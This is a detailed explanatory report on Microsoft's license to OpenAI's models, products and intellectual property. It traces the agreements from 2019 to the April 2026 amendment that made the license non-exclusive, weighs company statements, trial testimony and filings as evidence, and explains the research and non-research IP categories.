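# Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and intellectual property through 2032

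## The license in brief and how its terms are known

Microsoft has a license to use OpenAI's models and products, and the intellectual property behind them, through 2032. The license was exclusive until 27 April 2026, when the two companies announced an amended agreement that made it non-exclusive. OpenAI may now license the same technology to other companies, including Microsoft's competitors. The announcement, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), has fewer than 300 words but is the best public source for the current terms. Neither company is known to have published the contract.

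Microsoft was founded in 1975 and sells Windows, Office and Azure, a cloud service that lets customers rent computing power in Microsoft's data centers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software.

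OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose and whose directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' profit. It took this form in an October 2025 recapitalization that gave its investors ordinary shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent afterward. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, a joint statement by the two companies, valued that stake at about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025).

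### A license compared with shares, cloud services and API access

Suppose a cook has invented a sauce with a secret recipe, and a supermarket chain wants to make money from it. The chain could buy part of the cook's company, which would give it a share of the profits but no right to copy the recipe. It could rent ovens to the cook. It could buy the sauce by the jar without learning the recipe. Or it could license the recipe. The cook would share the recipe but still own it, and the chain could make the sauce in its own factories and sell it under its own name, on agreed terms and for an agreed number of years.

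Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, sells it Azure services, and holds a license to its models and intellectual property. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Money flows in different directions in these three relationships, and the companies can change one without changing the others. The April 2026 amendment, for instance, ended the license's exclusivity but left the shareholding unchanged. The companies have not said publicly that the license depends on Microsoft keeping its shares, although the contract might require this.

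An API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model and receives answers. A business with API access pays for answers from a model that runs in someone else's data center. It never holds the model, and it loses the service if the provider withdraws it.

A licensee can be in a much stronger position if its license lets it hold a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer for anything. Microsoft keeps rights to both, according to the October 2025 statement.

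Under an exclusive license, the owner promises not to grant the same rights to anyone else. A non-exclusive license includes no such promise. Even under an exclusive license, the owner may keep using the technology to the extent the contract allows, and OpenAI sold ChatGPT to the public throughout the years when Microsoft's license was exclusive. In the example, the chain keeps its recipe and its factories, but the cook may now sell a copy of the recipe to the supermarket across the road. Losing exclusivity therefore did not reduce what Microsoft may do with the models, but OpenAI may now grant rivals the same rights.

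### The agreements in order

Microsoft and OpenAI have reworked their relationship several times since 2019. The entries below up to January 2025 are based on the companies' announcements from the time, except for the 2021 investment, which Microsoft confirmed only in January 2023.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the license |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI names Microsoft its preferred partner for bringing its technology to market |
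| September 2020 | Microsoft announces a license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model | The license to that model is exclusive |
| 2021 | Microsoft invests a second time | The companies publish no license terms |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a multiyear investment of billions of dollars | Microsoft may use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gives up its exclusive hold on OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal | Access to OpenAI's intellectual property continues through 2030 |
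| October 2025 | The companies sign a new definitive agreement alongside the recapitalization | Rights to models and products now run through 2032 and remain exclusive for the time being |
| February 2026 | Amazon agrees to invest $50 billion in OpenAI | Microsoft's license is still exclusive |
| April 2026 | The companies amend their agreement | The license becomes non-exclusive; 2032 stands |

Amazon's place on the list matters because its cloud business competes with Azure. By 31 July 2026 Amazon had paid the full $50 billion and held about 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

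### What each kind of evidence is worth

The companies' own statements are the primary source on what Microsoft may do today. Both parties to the contract stand behind them, and they are the only first-hand account of the terms since April 2026. Microsoft also has a legal reason to be careful, because it is publicly traded and could be sued for misleading investors about something important. Its insider trading policy lists changes to a significant contract with a major customer or partner as a common example of information that may matter to investors.

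The companies' public statements summarize the license and are not the binding text. In April they announced that OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft, a fixed percentage of OpenAI's sales, would continue "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap", without disclosing the percentage or the cap. They also wrote that OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what the products need. That phrase is hard to interpret without the contract, because if Microsoft cannot support a feature, it would seem to have nothing left to choose. They gave the license's end date only as "through 2032", with no day or month.

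Two summaries of the same contract can also differ. According to the October 2025 joint statement, Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. On Microsoft's earnings call the next day, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that the revenue share, the exclusive rights and Azure's API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". The joint statement did not give 2030 as an end date for the exclusive rights. Only the contract could show whether Nadella was reporting a term that the statement left out or compressing several terms into one line.

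The April statement also does not specify how much of the October agreement remains in force. In October the companies described separate rules for research methods, an exclusion for consumer hardware, and safety guardrails on the most advanced models. They mentioned none of these in April. An amendment normally changes only the terms it addresses, so the October rules probably still apply where the April changes do not contradict them, but the companies have not confirmed this.

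Exhibits from *Musk v. Altman* rank next. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, and the case brought internal documents into the public record. An exhibit is better evidence of a term's exact wording than any press statement, because it is the document itself. But it shows only what the parties had agreed or were discussing on its date, and a later amendment may have replaced the passage. Litigants also choose exhibits to win a case, so the exhibits may not give a complete picture of the contract.

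Microsoft's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are the most reliable source on the money involved, but a poor source on the license terms. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) quotes a filing in which Microsoft reported total funding commitments to OpenAI of $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by 30 September 2025. Later filings added sales figures. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, reports that Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including both Azure services and revenue share. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports from the quarterly filing that the figure for the following quarter was $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. None of these totals shows how much Microsoft earns from using the license in its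 own products.

Conclusions that others draw from Microsoft's filings deserve more caution than the filings themselves. Microsoft uses the equity method of accounting, which means it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Readers can estimate OpenAI's total from that share, and the $11.5 billion loss in the Windows Central headline comes from this sort of reasoning. Even if the figure in the filing is exact, the estimate depends on the stake assumed. At 27 percent, a loss of $11.5 billion would put about $3.1 billion on Microsoft's books. But the October 2025 statement also gives a stake of 32.5 percent, before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, and at that stake the same $3.1 billion would imply a loss of only about $9.5 billion.

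Press reports rank last among the sources, though their reliability varies. A report that copies a number from a filing is nearly as reliable as the filing. Much of what the public has heard about percentages and caps comes from reports that rely on unnamed people for contract terms. Those reports may well be right, but readers cannot check the wording of the terms or see the conditions attached to them.

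### Whether OpenAI's stock market filing will reveal the contract

OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO) is the most likely way the contract's text could become public. On 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document that US companies file before an IPO. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* quotes its explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." OpenAI added that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. A confidential submission lets regulators review a company's finances before investors see them (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Outsiders therefore learned nothing about the Microsoft agreement from the filing.

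OpenAI's executives have since pointed to a listing in 2027. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). No public version of the S-1 is known as of early December 2026, so no public filing by OpenAI has disclosed the agreement.

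A public S-1 from OpenAI would very probably have to include its agreement with Microsoft. The SEC's rule on exhibits, Item 601 of Regulation S-K, has long required a company that registers shares to attach its material contracts. The rule exempts agreements that ordinarily accompany the company's kind of business, but with exceptions. A company must generally file even an ordinary contract if the other party is a shareholder named in the registration document, which has to name anyone who owns more than 5 percent. Microsoft owns about five times that. A company must also file a contract on which its business substantially depends, and it would be easy to argue that OpenAI's business depends that much on its agreement with Microsoft, its primary cloud partner.

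The same rule has not led Microsoft to publish the contract. The exhibit list in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, has 17 entries under the number for material contracts. They are stock plans, pay and severance plans, indemnification agreements and the 2014 letter offering Nadella the job of chief executive, and none is an agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft does not explain the omission, but it states elsewhere in the report that it believes its research and product development "are not materially dependent on any single license". That belief gives it an argument for leaving out the OpenAI license. OpenAI could hardly use the same argument, because Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders, and that would count under the rule whether or not OpenAI depended on the contract.

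Even a filed contract might have gaps, because the SEC lets companies black out passages that are not material and that they treat as confidential. OpenAI could try to do this for technical schedules or prices, but it would be harder to argue that the percentage and cap of the revenue share are immaterial. Publication is also not close. Under the SEC staff's procedure for confidential drafts, a company must make its registration document public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so OpenAI could keep the contract private until a few weeks before a listing. It is also raising about $30 billion privately, which Kitson reports is partly to strengthen its position in case the 2027 flotation is delayed.

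## The agreements of 2019 to January 2025

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Quartz (2026) gave the same figures in its coverage of the Musk trial, and they add up to the $13 billion of commitments in Microsoft's securities filings. The technology rights Microsoft received are harder to establish than the amounts, because the companies described the license only briefly when they announced the 2019 and 2023 deals and kept the 2021 deal quiet for almost two years.

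### The 2019 contract

In July 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory with large computing bills and no commercial product. When it announced the Microsoft deal, it said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus (OpenAI, 2019). It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them.

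Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in the Musk case. Brockman called the investment cash, but Altman told the New York Times that most of it would go toward computing power, as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. Microsoft was to become OpenAI's only supplier of computing, so much of the money would return to it as cloud revenue. An ordinary cloud customer would not have offered Microsoft a license to its technology.

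The contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short post on the technology news site The Verge, gives the contract's length, 36 pages, and its definition of AGI, but no license terms. Evidence on those terms comes from what executives told reporters in 2019 and from other documents and testimony in the Musk case.

"OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. He added that OpenAI would refuse to license a technology if that went against its mission. On this account, Microsoft had no standing right to everything OpenAI made and was only the preferred partner for whatever OpenAI chose to license.

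Brockman had a motive to stress how much freedom OpenAI had kept, because he was answering a question about whether the deal betrayed its founding philosophy. GeekWire's phrase, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, also sounds broader than a series of optional grants. The two descriptions are consistent if the contract set general terms and let OpenAI decide which technologies they covered. The license clauses in the exhibit would settle the question.

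The announced purpose of the license was for Microsoft to bring OpenAI's research to market. The companies described the agreement as "multi-year" but did not give a number of years, as GeekWire noted when they announced it. OpenAI continued to own its technology, and the license covered only "pre-AGI" technologies, not AGI.

Separately from the license, Microsoft also gained some power over OpenAI's corporate decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, gave investors in the for-profit arm approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had put in, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent, so no Major Decision could pass without its consent. This veto was useful to Microsoft as a licensee because it could, for example, have stopped OpenAI from merging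 with one of Microsoft's competitors.

### How a "preferred partner" came to hold an exclusive license

In the headline of its press release, Microsoft (2019) announced an "exclusive computing partnership". "Exclusive" referred to where OpenAI would get its computing power, not to who could license its models. For licensing, OpenAI used the phrase "preferred partner", which does not by itself rule out other licensees.

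Fourteen months later Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive license to GPT-3. If OpenAI decided technology by technology what to license, as Brockman had said, it could give Microsoft exclusive rights to GPT-3 while Microsoft remained only the preferred partner for the rest. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's lawyer treated the GPT-3 license as a distinct event when he took Nadella through three milestones, which GeekWire lists as the 2019 announcement, the 2020 license and the 2023 investment.

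According to an unconfirmed report, the 2019 deal also gave Microsoft an exclusive license to a single model for one year. That would fit the same pattern of exclusivity for a particular model, but neither OpenAI's 2019 announcement nor GeekWire's account of the court documents mentions such a term.

Musk publicly complained about the GPT-3 license, writing that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman messaged him privately in October 2020 to explain the deal, and the exchange appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," Altman wrote. He added that OpenAI had kept the autonomy to release its work itself and would keep providing API access to everyone.

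Both companies could therefore earn money from GPT-3 at the same time, even from the same customer. OpenAI could sell API access, and Microsoft could build its copy of the model into its own software. The license presumably prevented any third company from having its own copy.

Altman wrote this privately within weeks of the announcement, which makes it better evidence than a press release. But he was also trying to placate a critic, so he had a reason to play down what OpenAI had given away. His justification was that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without many billions of dollars, and he thought Microsoft could supply them with the least compromise. Musk was not persuaded and told him to "at least change the name".

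### The 2021 and 2023 investments

By late October 2020 Altman was asking Musk for advice about another Microsoft investment. The following February he told Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them a lot of money quickly, according to emails that GeekWire quotes. The companies closed the deal, for up to $2 billion, in March 2021. It probably included the 2019 option on a second billion, since a separate billion would have brought Microsoft's commitments to $14 billion. The quoted emails do not show which terms Altman was willing to change, so it is unclear whether the license widened in 2021.

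In April 2022, before the next and much larger deal, Nadella was thinking about ownership of the technology. He wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reports. In the early 1980s IBM relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system, but Microsoft kept the right to license that system to other manufacturers. The software became more valuable than the machines it ran on, and most of that value went to Microsoft.

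Nadella testified at the trial that the comparison worried him because Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI. Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. He called the decision to back OpenAI a "one-way door". He therefore wanted access to the intellectual property that the partnership produced, which a license could provide. He also wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge, which depended on its employees.

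The $10 billion investment followed in January 2023. In *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, Albergotti (2023) cited people familiar with the agreement who said that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money by that November, and that a significant portion of the funding would come as cloud computing purchases. Microsoft's later filings are consistent with payment in stages, since they show it had not paid the full total by September 2025.

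The 2023 agreement also widened Microsoft's rights, giving it greater access to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to commercialize its intellectual property, and the right to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, brought out these terms when he questioned Nadella (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

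These exclusive rights covered OpenAI's intellectual property in general, whereas the GPT-3 license covered one model. Exclusivity had therefore expanded by January 2023 at the latest. This may have happened in the 2021 deal, but no published account of that deal's license terms has established it.

### Nadella's testimony on what the deals conveyed

Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026 that Microsoft had provided $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing across the three deals, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. He said Microsoft had received an exclusive license to use OpenAI's technology and make it commercially available, a financial return, and OpenAI's "know-how".

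Know-how is the practical knowledge that a model's weights do not contain, such as how to prepare training data or respond when a training run goes wrong. Some of it can be written down, but much of it stays with the people who do the work. This helps explain why Microsoft wanted both a license and its own employees inside OpenAI.

Reports of the trial agree that Microsoft could initially place 20 employees at OpenAI, but they differ on how many it could add after that. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft is entitled to one embedded employee for every ten OpenAI employees. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would be a Microsoft employee. The difference is large because OpenAI has thousands of employees, many of whom are not engineers. Neither account includes the number Microsoft has actually placed there.

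Nadella also listed among Microsoft's contributions that it had allowed OpenAI to keep the right to commercialize its own technology. Although OpenAI owned the technology, counting this as a contribution makes sense if Microsoft thought an exclusive license could have barred even the owner from selling ChatGPT and API access. The description also suited Microsoft's defense. Musk accused the company of helping to divert a charity from its purpose, and Nadella could reply that he understood the retained right as integral to the nonprofit's mission. Musk's side had the opposite interest, but its questioning also established that the license was exclusive and that OpenAI could still sell its technology.

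The reports conflict on whether the early agreements covered AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft gained access to it in 2023, while Piedmont Exedra reports that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no rights after AGI and that the 2025 restructuring added them. The companies' October 2025 statement supports the later date because it presents rights to post-AGI models as new.

Nadella told the court that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026). This is a fair description of the license, since permission to use a model gives no power over the company that made it, but it omits Microsoft's veto over major decisions. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who ran the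 company. However, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in a deposition that the veto extended to OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation.

### November 2023 as a test of the license

On 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit fired Altman. Mira Murati, the technology chief and the board's choice for interim chief executive, told Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out, according to GeekWire. Within days, hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and GitHub, its service for software developers, and now had to consider what it would have left if OpenAI collapsed.

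Nadella first answered the same day, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). He wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" for its plans. He went much further in an interview for On With Kara Swisher (2023), a technology journalist's podcast, saying, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft could keep serving the product and also continue the two companies' joint work by itself, because it had the people, the computing power and the data.

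The part of the claim about existing products is well supported. Albergotti reported during the crisis that Microsoft's rights would let it keep running OpenAI's current models on its own servers if the relationship broke down. Altman's 2020 message also supports this, since Microsoft already had its own copy of GPT-3. Microsoft also owned the data centers, so Copilot would probably have kept working immediately after a collapse.

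US bankruptcy law might also have helped Microsoft. If a bankrupt company abandons a contract that licenses its intellectual property, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee keep its existing rights for the rest of the term, provided it keeps paying what it owes for them. The licensee cannot make the bankrupt company develop anything new, so Microsoft would have been left with the models it already had while competitors such as Google released better ones.

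Microsoft's right to build the next models itself is much less certain. Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", and his later testimony about know-how partly supports this. But when Microsoft described its rights in January 2025, it referred to use within its products, which is narrower than a right to develop successors to OpenAI's models. The October 2025 agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, and the companies presented this as a change. The earlier contract therefore probably restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, although the restriction might have had little effect if OpenAI no longer existed to enforce it.

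The claim was weakest on people. Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft had the people it needed, but in the same interview he said that any organization ultimately depends on its "human capital". Microsoft's actions that weekend fit the second remark better. Its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to house Altman's team, and Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. GeekWire reported that Microsoft estimated absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The money would have matched the employees' pay and the value of the shares they stood to lose.

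The $25 billion that Microsoft considered spending to hire OpenAI's employees was nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI in all three deals. Part of its motive was defensive, because Nadella thought the worst outcome would be for the staff to leave and join competitors. Even so, Microsoft would have had less reason to consider spending that much if it already had everything it needed to continue alone.

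Doubts about whether Microsoft could make full use of the technology it had licensed surfaced again while the two companies were negotiating OpenAI's restructuring. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* relayed a claim that it could not. The claim is secondhand and dates from a period when each side had an interest in making the other look weak, but it concerns know-how, which is the hardest thing to transfer through a license. Weights and code are enough to run a model, but improving it takes people who understand how OpenAI trained it.

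At the trial, Molo asked Nadella about the interview, particularly his remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, which would not have vanished if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The American Bazaar reports that he also said he was trying to tell customers as clearly as possible that they could count on Microsoft. His claim was well founded if he was promising customers that Copilot would keep running, but it went well beyond the known terms if he meant that Microsoft could replace OpenAI "without a blip", another phrase from the interview.

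OpenAI reinstated Altman within days, so Microsoft never had to rely on the license alone.

### The January 2025 statement

In January 2025, Microsoft gave its fullest public description of the license up to then. It did so because Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI with other partners, had raised the question of how much of its special position Microsoft still had. Microsoft wrote that the key elements of the partnership would stay in place "for the duration of our contract through 2030", including rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use within products like Copilot.

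Microsoft's 2025 description went further than the 2019 announcement. In 2019, OpenAI planned to license "some" of its technologies, but the 2025 description contained no such qualifier. It also included infrastructure as well as models, although Microsoft did not explain whether that meant the software that runs the models, the design of the data centers or both. The description also made public an end date of 2030. Because Microsoft presented 2030 as the end of an existing contract, one of the earlier deals must have set that date, most likely the one from 2023.

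Microsoft called OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure but did not use the word "exclusive" for its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. The license was still exclusive, however. Nadella described it that way under oath, and in October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue for the time being. The two arrangements are easy to confuse, but exclusivity over the API determined where other businesses could buy access to OpenAI's models and did not affect Microsoft's right to use them in Copilot.

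Microsoft later described its rights in almost the same way in a securities filing. It held rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products", according to the newsletter Deep Quarry, which quoted the filing. Both descriptions tie the rights to Microsoft's own products, and neither mentions a right to pass the models on to other companies or to train new ones from them.

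## What the license covers and what it leaves out

The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI divides the license into separate categories, replacing the broad description in Microsoft's January 2025 statement. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to research IP, meaning OpenAI's confidential development methods and internal-only models, end sooner. Microsoft also keeps rights to non-research IP, which includes model weights and data center technology, but it has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

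### Models and products

A product such as ChatGPT consists of a model and a lot of ordinary software around it. That software stores conversations, runs web searches and selects the information to send to the model. It matters even more for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual property law, describes OpenAI's Frontier as a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of agents. A company with rights only to OpenAI's models would have to write its own version of Frontier, while one with rights to OpenAI's products might not.

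The companies have not explained exactly what the product rights cover. The contract might let Microsoft copy ChatGPT's code into Copilot, or it might allow something narrower. It is also unclear whether the rights include brand names, which technology licenses often leave out or treat separately.

Intellectual property includes copyright, which protects code, patents, which protect inventions, and trade secrets, which are valuable information that the owner keeps confidential. Permission to use a trade secret is of little use until the owner shares it, so Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods depend on what OpenAI has to hand over, how soon and in what form. The companies have not disclosed any of these terms.

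### What a holder can do with each part of a model

The October 2025 statement names four parts of a model's technology without explaining them: architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code. A formula for estimating rent illustrates all four. Suppose monthly rent equals *a* times the floor area plus *b* times the number of bedrooms. The form of the formula is its architecture. The values of *a* and *b* are its weights, which a computer finds by adjusting them until the formula roughly matches thousands of real rents. If the weights are 20 and 150, the estimate for a 60-square-meter flat with two bedrooms is 20 × 60 + 150 × 2, or 1,500. The program that calculates this estimate is the inference code. Fine-tuning code would adjust *a* and *b* further, using a smaller set of rents from another city, so that the formula worked there too.

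A large language model has a far more complicated architecture and billions of weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Someone who has a model's architecture, weights and inference code can run the finished model on as many machines as they can afford. If they have only the architecture, they can build a model of the same design, but it will produce nonsense until they train it, which is the expensive part. If they have only the weights, they have a very long list of numbers and no formula to put them into.

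Inference code is the easiest of these parts to replace, because a skilled team with the weights and architecture can write its own. OpenAI's version is still valuable. Better code for dividing work among chips or handling many requests at once can make a model much cheaper to run, and even a small saving per request adds up for a company with as many users as Microsoft.

Fine-tuning code lets a holder change a model's behavior without training it from scratch. Microsoft could use it, for instance, to make a model better at spreadsheets by training it further on examples of spreadsheet work. But the contract may prohibit some uses that are technically possible. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) notes that Microsoft faces certain limits if it uses OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI itself.

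The companies did not mention training data or the code for a model's original training run, both of which are needed to reproduce a model from scratch. The training code probably counts as research IP because it would reveal OpenAI's confidential methods. The data is harder to classify because it is neither a method nor on the list of non-research IP. Much of it also belongs to publishers and other outsiders, so OpenAI cannot license that portion.

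### Research IP and a confusing sentence

The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Such a method might be a procedure for selecting training data or a way of rewarding a model for good answers. One example the companies gave, "models intended for internal deployment or research only", fits the definition poorly because a model is not a method, although an expert who examines one may learn something about how its developer made it.

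The companies' next sentence is confusing. "Beyond that," they wrote, "research IP does not include" a model's architecture, its weights, its inference and fine-tuning code, or any IP related to data center hardware and software. They ended the sentence with "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights".

"Beyond that" refers to internal-only models and makes them an exception. An internal-only model is research IP, and its weights and architecture presumably are too, since a model consists of little else. The weights and architecture of all other models are non-research IP. Without the exception, the two sentences would contradict each other, because an internal-only model would be research IP but its weights would not.

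OpenAI's copy of the joint statement has a comma after "Beyond that", but the copy on Microsoft's blog does not. Without the comma, a reader may take "that research IP" as a single phrase, which leaves the sentence without a subject. The missing comma does not support a different meaning.

Microsoft's license covers the model weights. The statement that research IP "does not include" them is easy to misread as excluding them from the whole license, but it excludes them only from that category. This benefits Microsoft, because its rights to research IP end sooner than its rights to models.

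Fortune (2025) correctly reported that Microsoft would not have access to OpenAI's consumer hardware, but it seems to have been mistaken in saying the same of "the model weights and core architectural details" of certain models. The companies announced no such restriction. Microsoft has rights to the weights and architecture of most models as non-research IP, and to those of internal-only models for as long as its research rights last.

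PPC Land, a marketing news site, correctly reported that research IP excludes the listed items and that Microsoft keeps its rights to them. The IPKat also concluded that Microsoft has rights to both types of IP. Glenn Lockwood, in online notes on the agreement, called the terms unclear and asked whether Microsoft keeps both types, "just with different terms", which it does.

The terms themselves leave some uncertainty about how to classify a model. If OpenAI builds a model as an internal experiment and later decides to sell it, the model probably changes category at that point, because a released model is plainly one of OpenAI's "models and products", but the companies have not confirmed this. A model that OpenAI lets a few customers test is harder to classify. So is a large internal model that OpenAI uses only to train a smaller one for sale. The smaller model is a product, but the larger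 one might remain research IP even though much of the product's ability comes from it.

The distinction between released models and models kept for internal use matters little in practice while Microsoft has rights to both. Once Microsoft's research rights end, OpenAI could keep its best model for internal use, and Microsoft would have no right to that model unless OpenAI released it.

Methods and code also overlap. If OpenAI's newest training technique exists mainly as fine-tuning code, OpenAI could accurately call it a confidential method, which would make it research IP, while Microsoft could just as accurately call it fine-tuning code, which is not research IP. A well-drafted contract would have a rule for such cases, but the public summary doesn't include one.

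### Six examples

The table applies the October 2025 terms to six kinds of technology.

| Item | Category | Does Microsoft have rights? | How sure the reading is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released flagship model | Non-research IP | Yes | Very sure. The companies named weights and wrote that Microsoft keeps the rights |
| A model kept for internal use | Research IP | Yes, for the shorter research period | Sure for a model that never leaves OpenAI, less so for one in limited testing |
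| An unpublished training method | Research IP | Yes, for the shorter research period | Sure, unless the method exists mainly as fine-tuning code |
| Software that serves a model to users | Non-research IP | Yes | Very sure. It is inference code, data center software or both |
| A data center chip design | Non-research IP | Yes, for the parts OpenAI owns | Fairly sure of the right, unsure when it ends |
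| A consumer device | Excluded | No | Sure for the device itself, unsure for the software on it |

OpenAI is developing its own AI processors and networking hardware with the chip company Broadcom, and Microsoft has its own chip program. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel asked Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip program. "All of it," Nadella replied. Patel asked whether consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft didn't have, and Nadella answered, "That's it."

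Nadella's remark is strong evidence about the chips, because it matches the statement and he heads the company that holds the rights. It is weaker evidence about the license as a whole, because he was agreeing to a quick question in conversation and did not discuss the different time limits or the conditions on AGI development.

Nadella also said that Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for its own use, and then extend it. *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own* (Nusca, 2025) covered the plan the next day. According to Nadella, Microsoft had also given OpenAI "a bunch of IP" to get it started, since the two companies had built supercomputers together.

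The end date of the chip rights is less clear. investingLive (2025), a financial news site, reported from the same interview that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's chip and hardware research through 2030. That date would make sense if chip designs were research IP, but the companies explicitly placed data center hardware outside that category and gave no separate date for it. The 2030 date might be an unpublished term, or someone might have mixed up the two categories.

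Rights to a design also do not guarantee a supply of chips. Broadcom may own parts of the design, and Microsoft would need its permission to use them. Someone also has to pay for production. The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the first phase would cost around $18 billion. Broadcom reportedly would not finance production unless Microsoft committed to buying about 40 percent of the chips, and Microsoft had not agreed. Sachin Katti, a manager at OpenAI, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message. If the report is right, whether Microsoft is willing to buy the chips may matter more to the project than its rights to the design.

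### The consumer hardware exclusion

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that "Microsoft's IP rights now exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware." The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had no such exclusion. This fits Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025), which reported four months earlier that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including any that OpenAI acquired.

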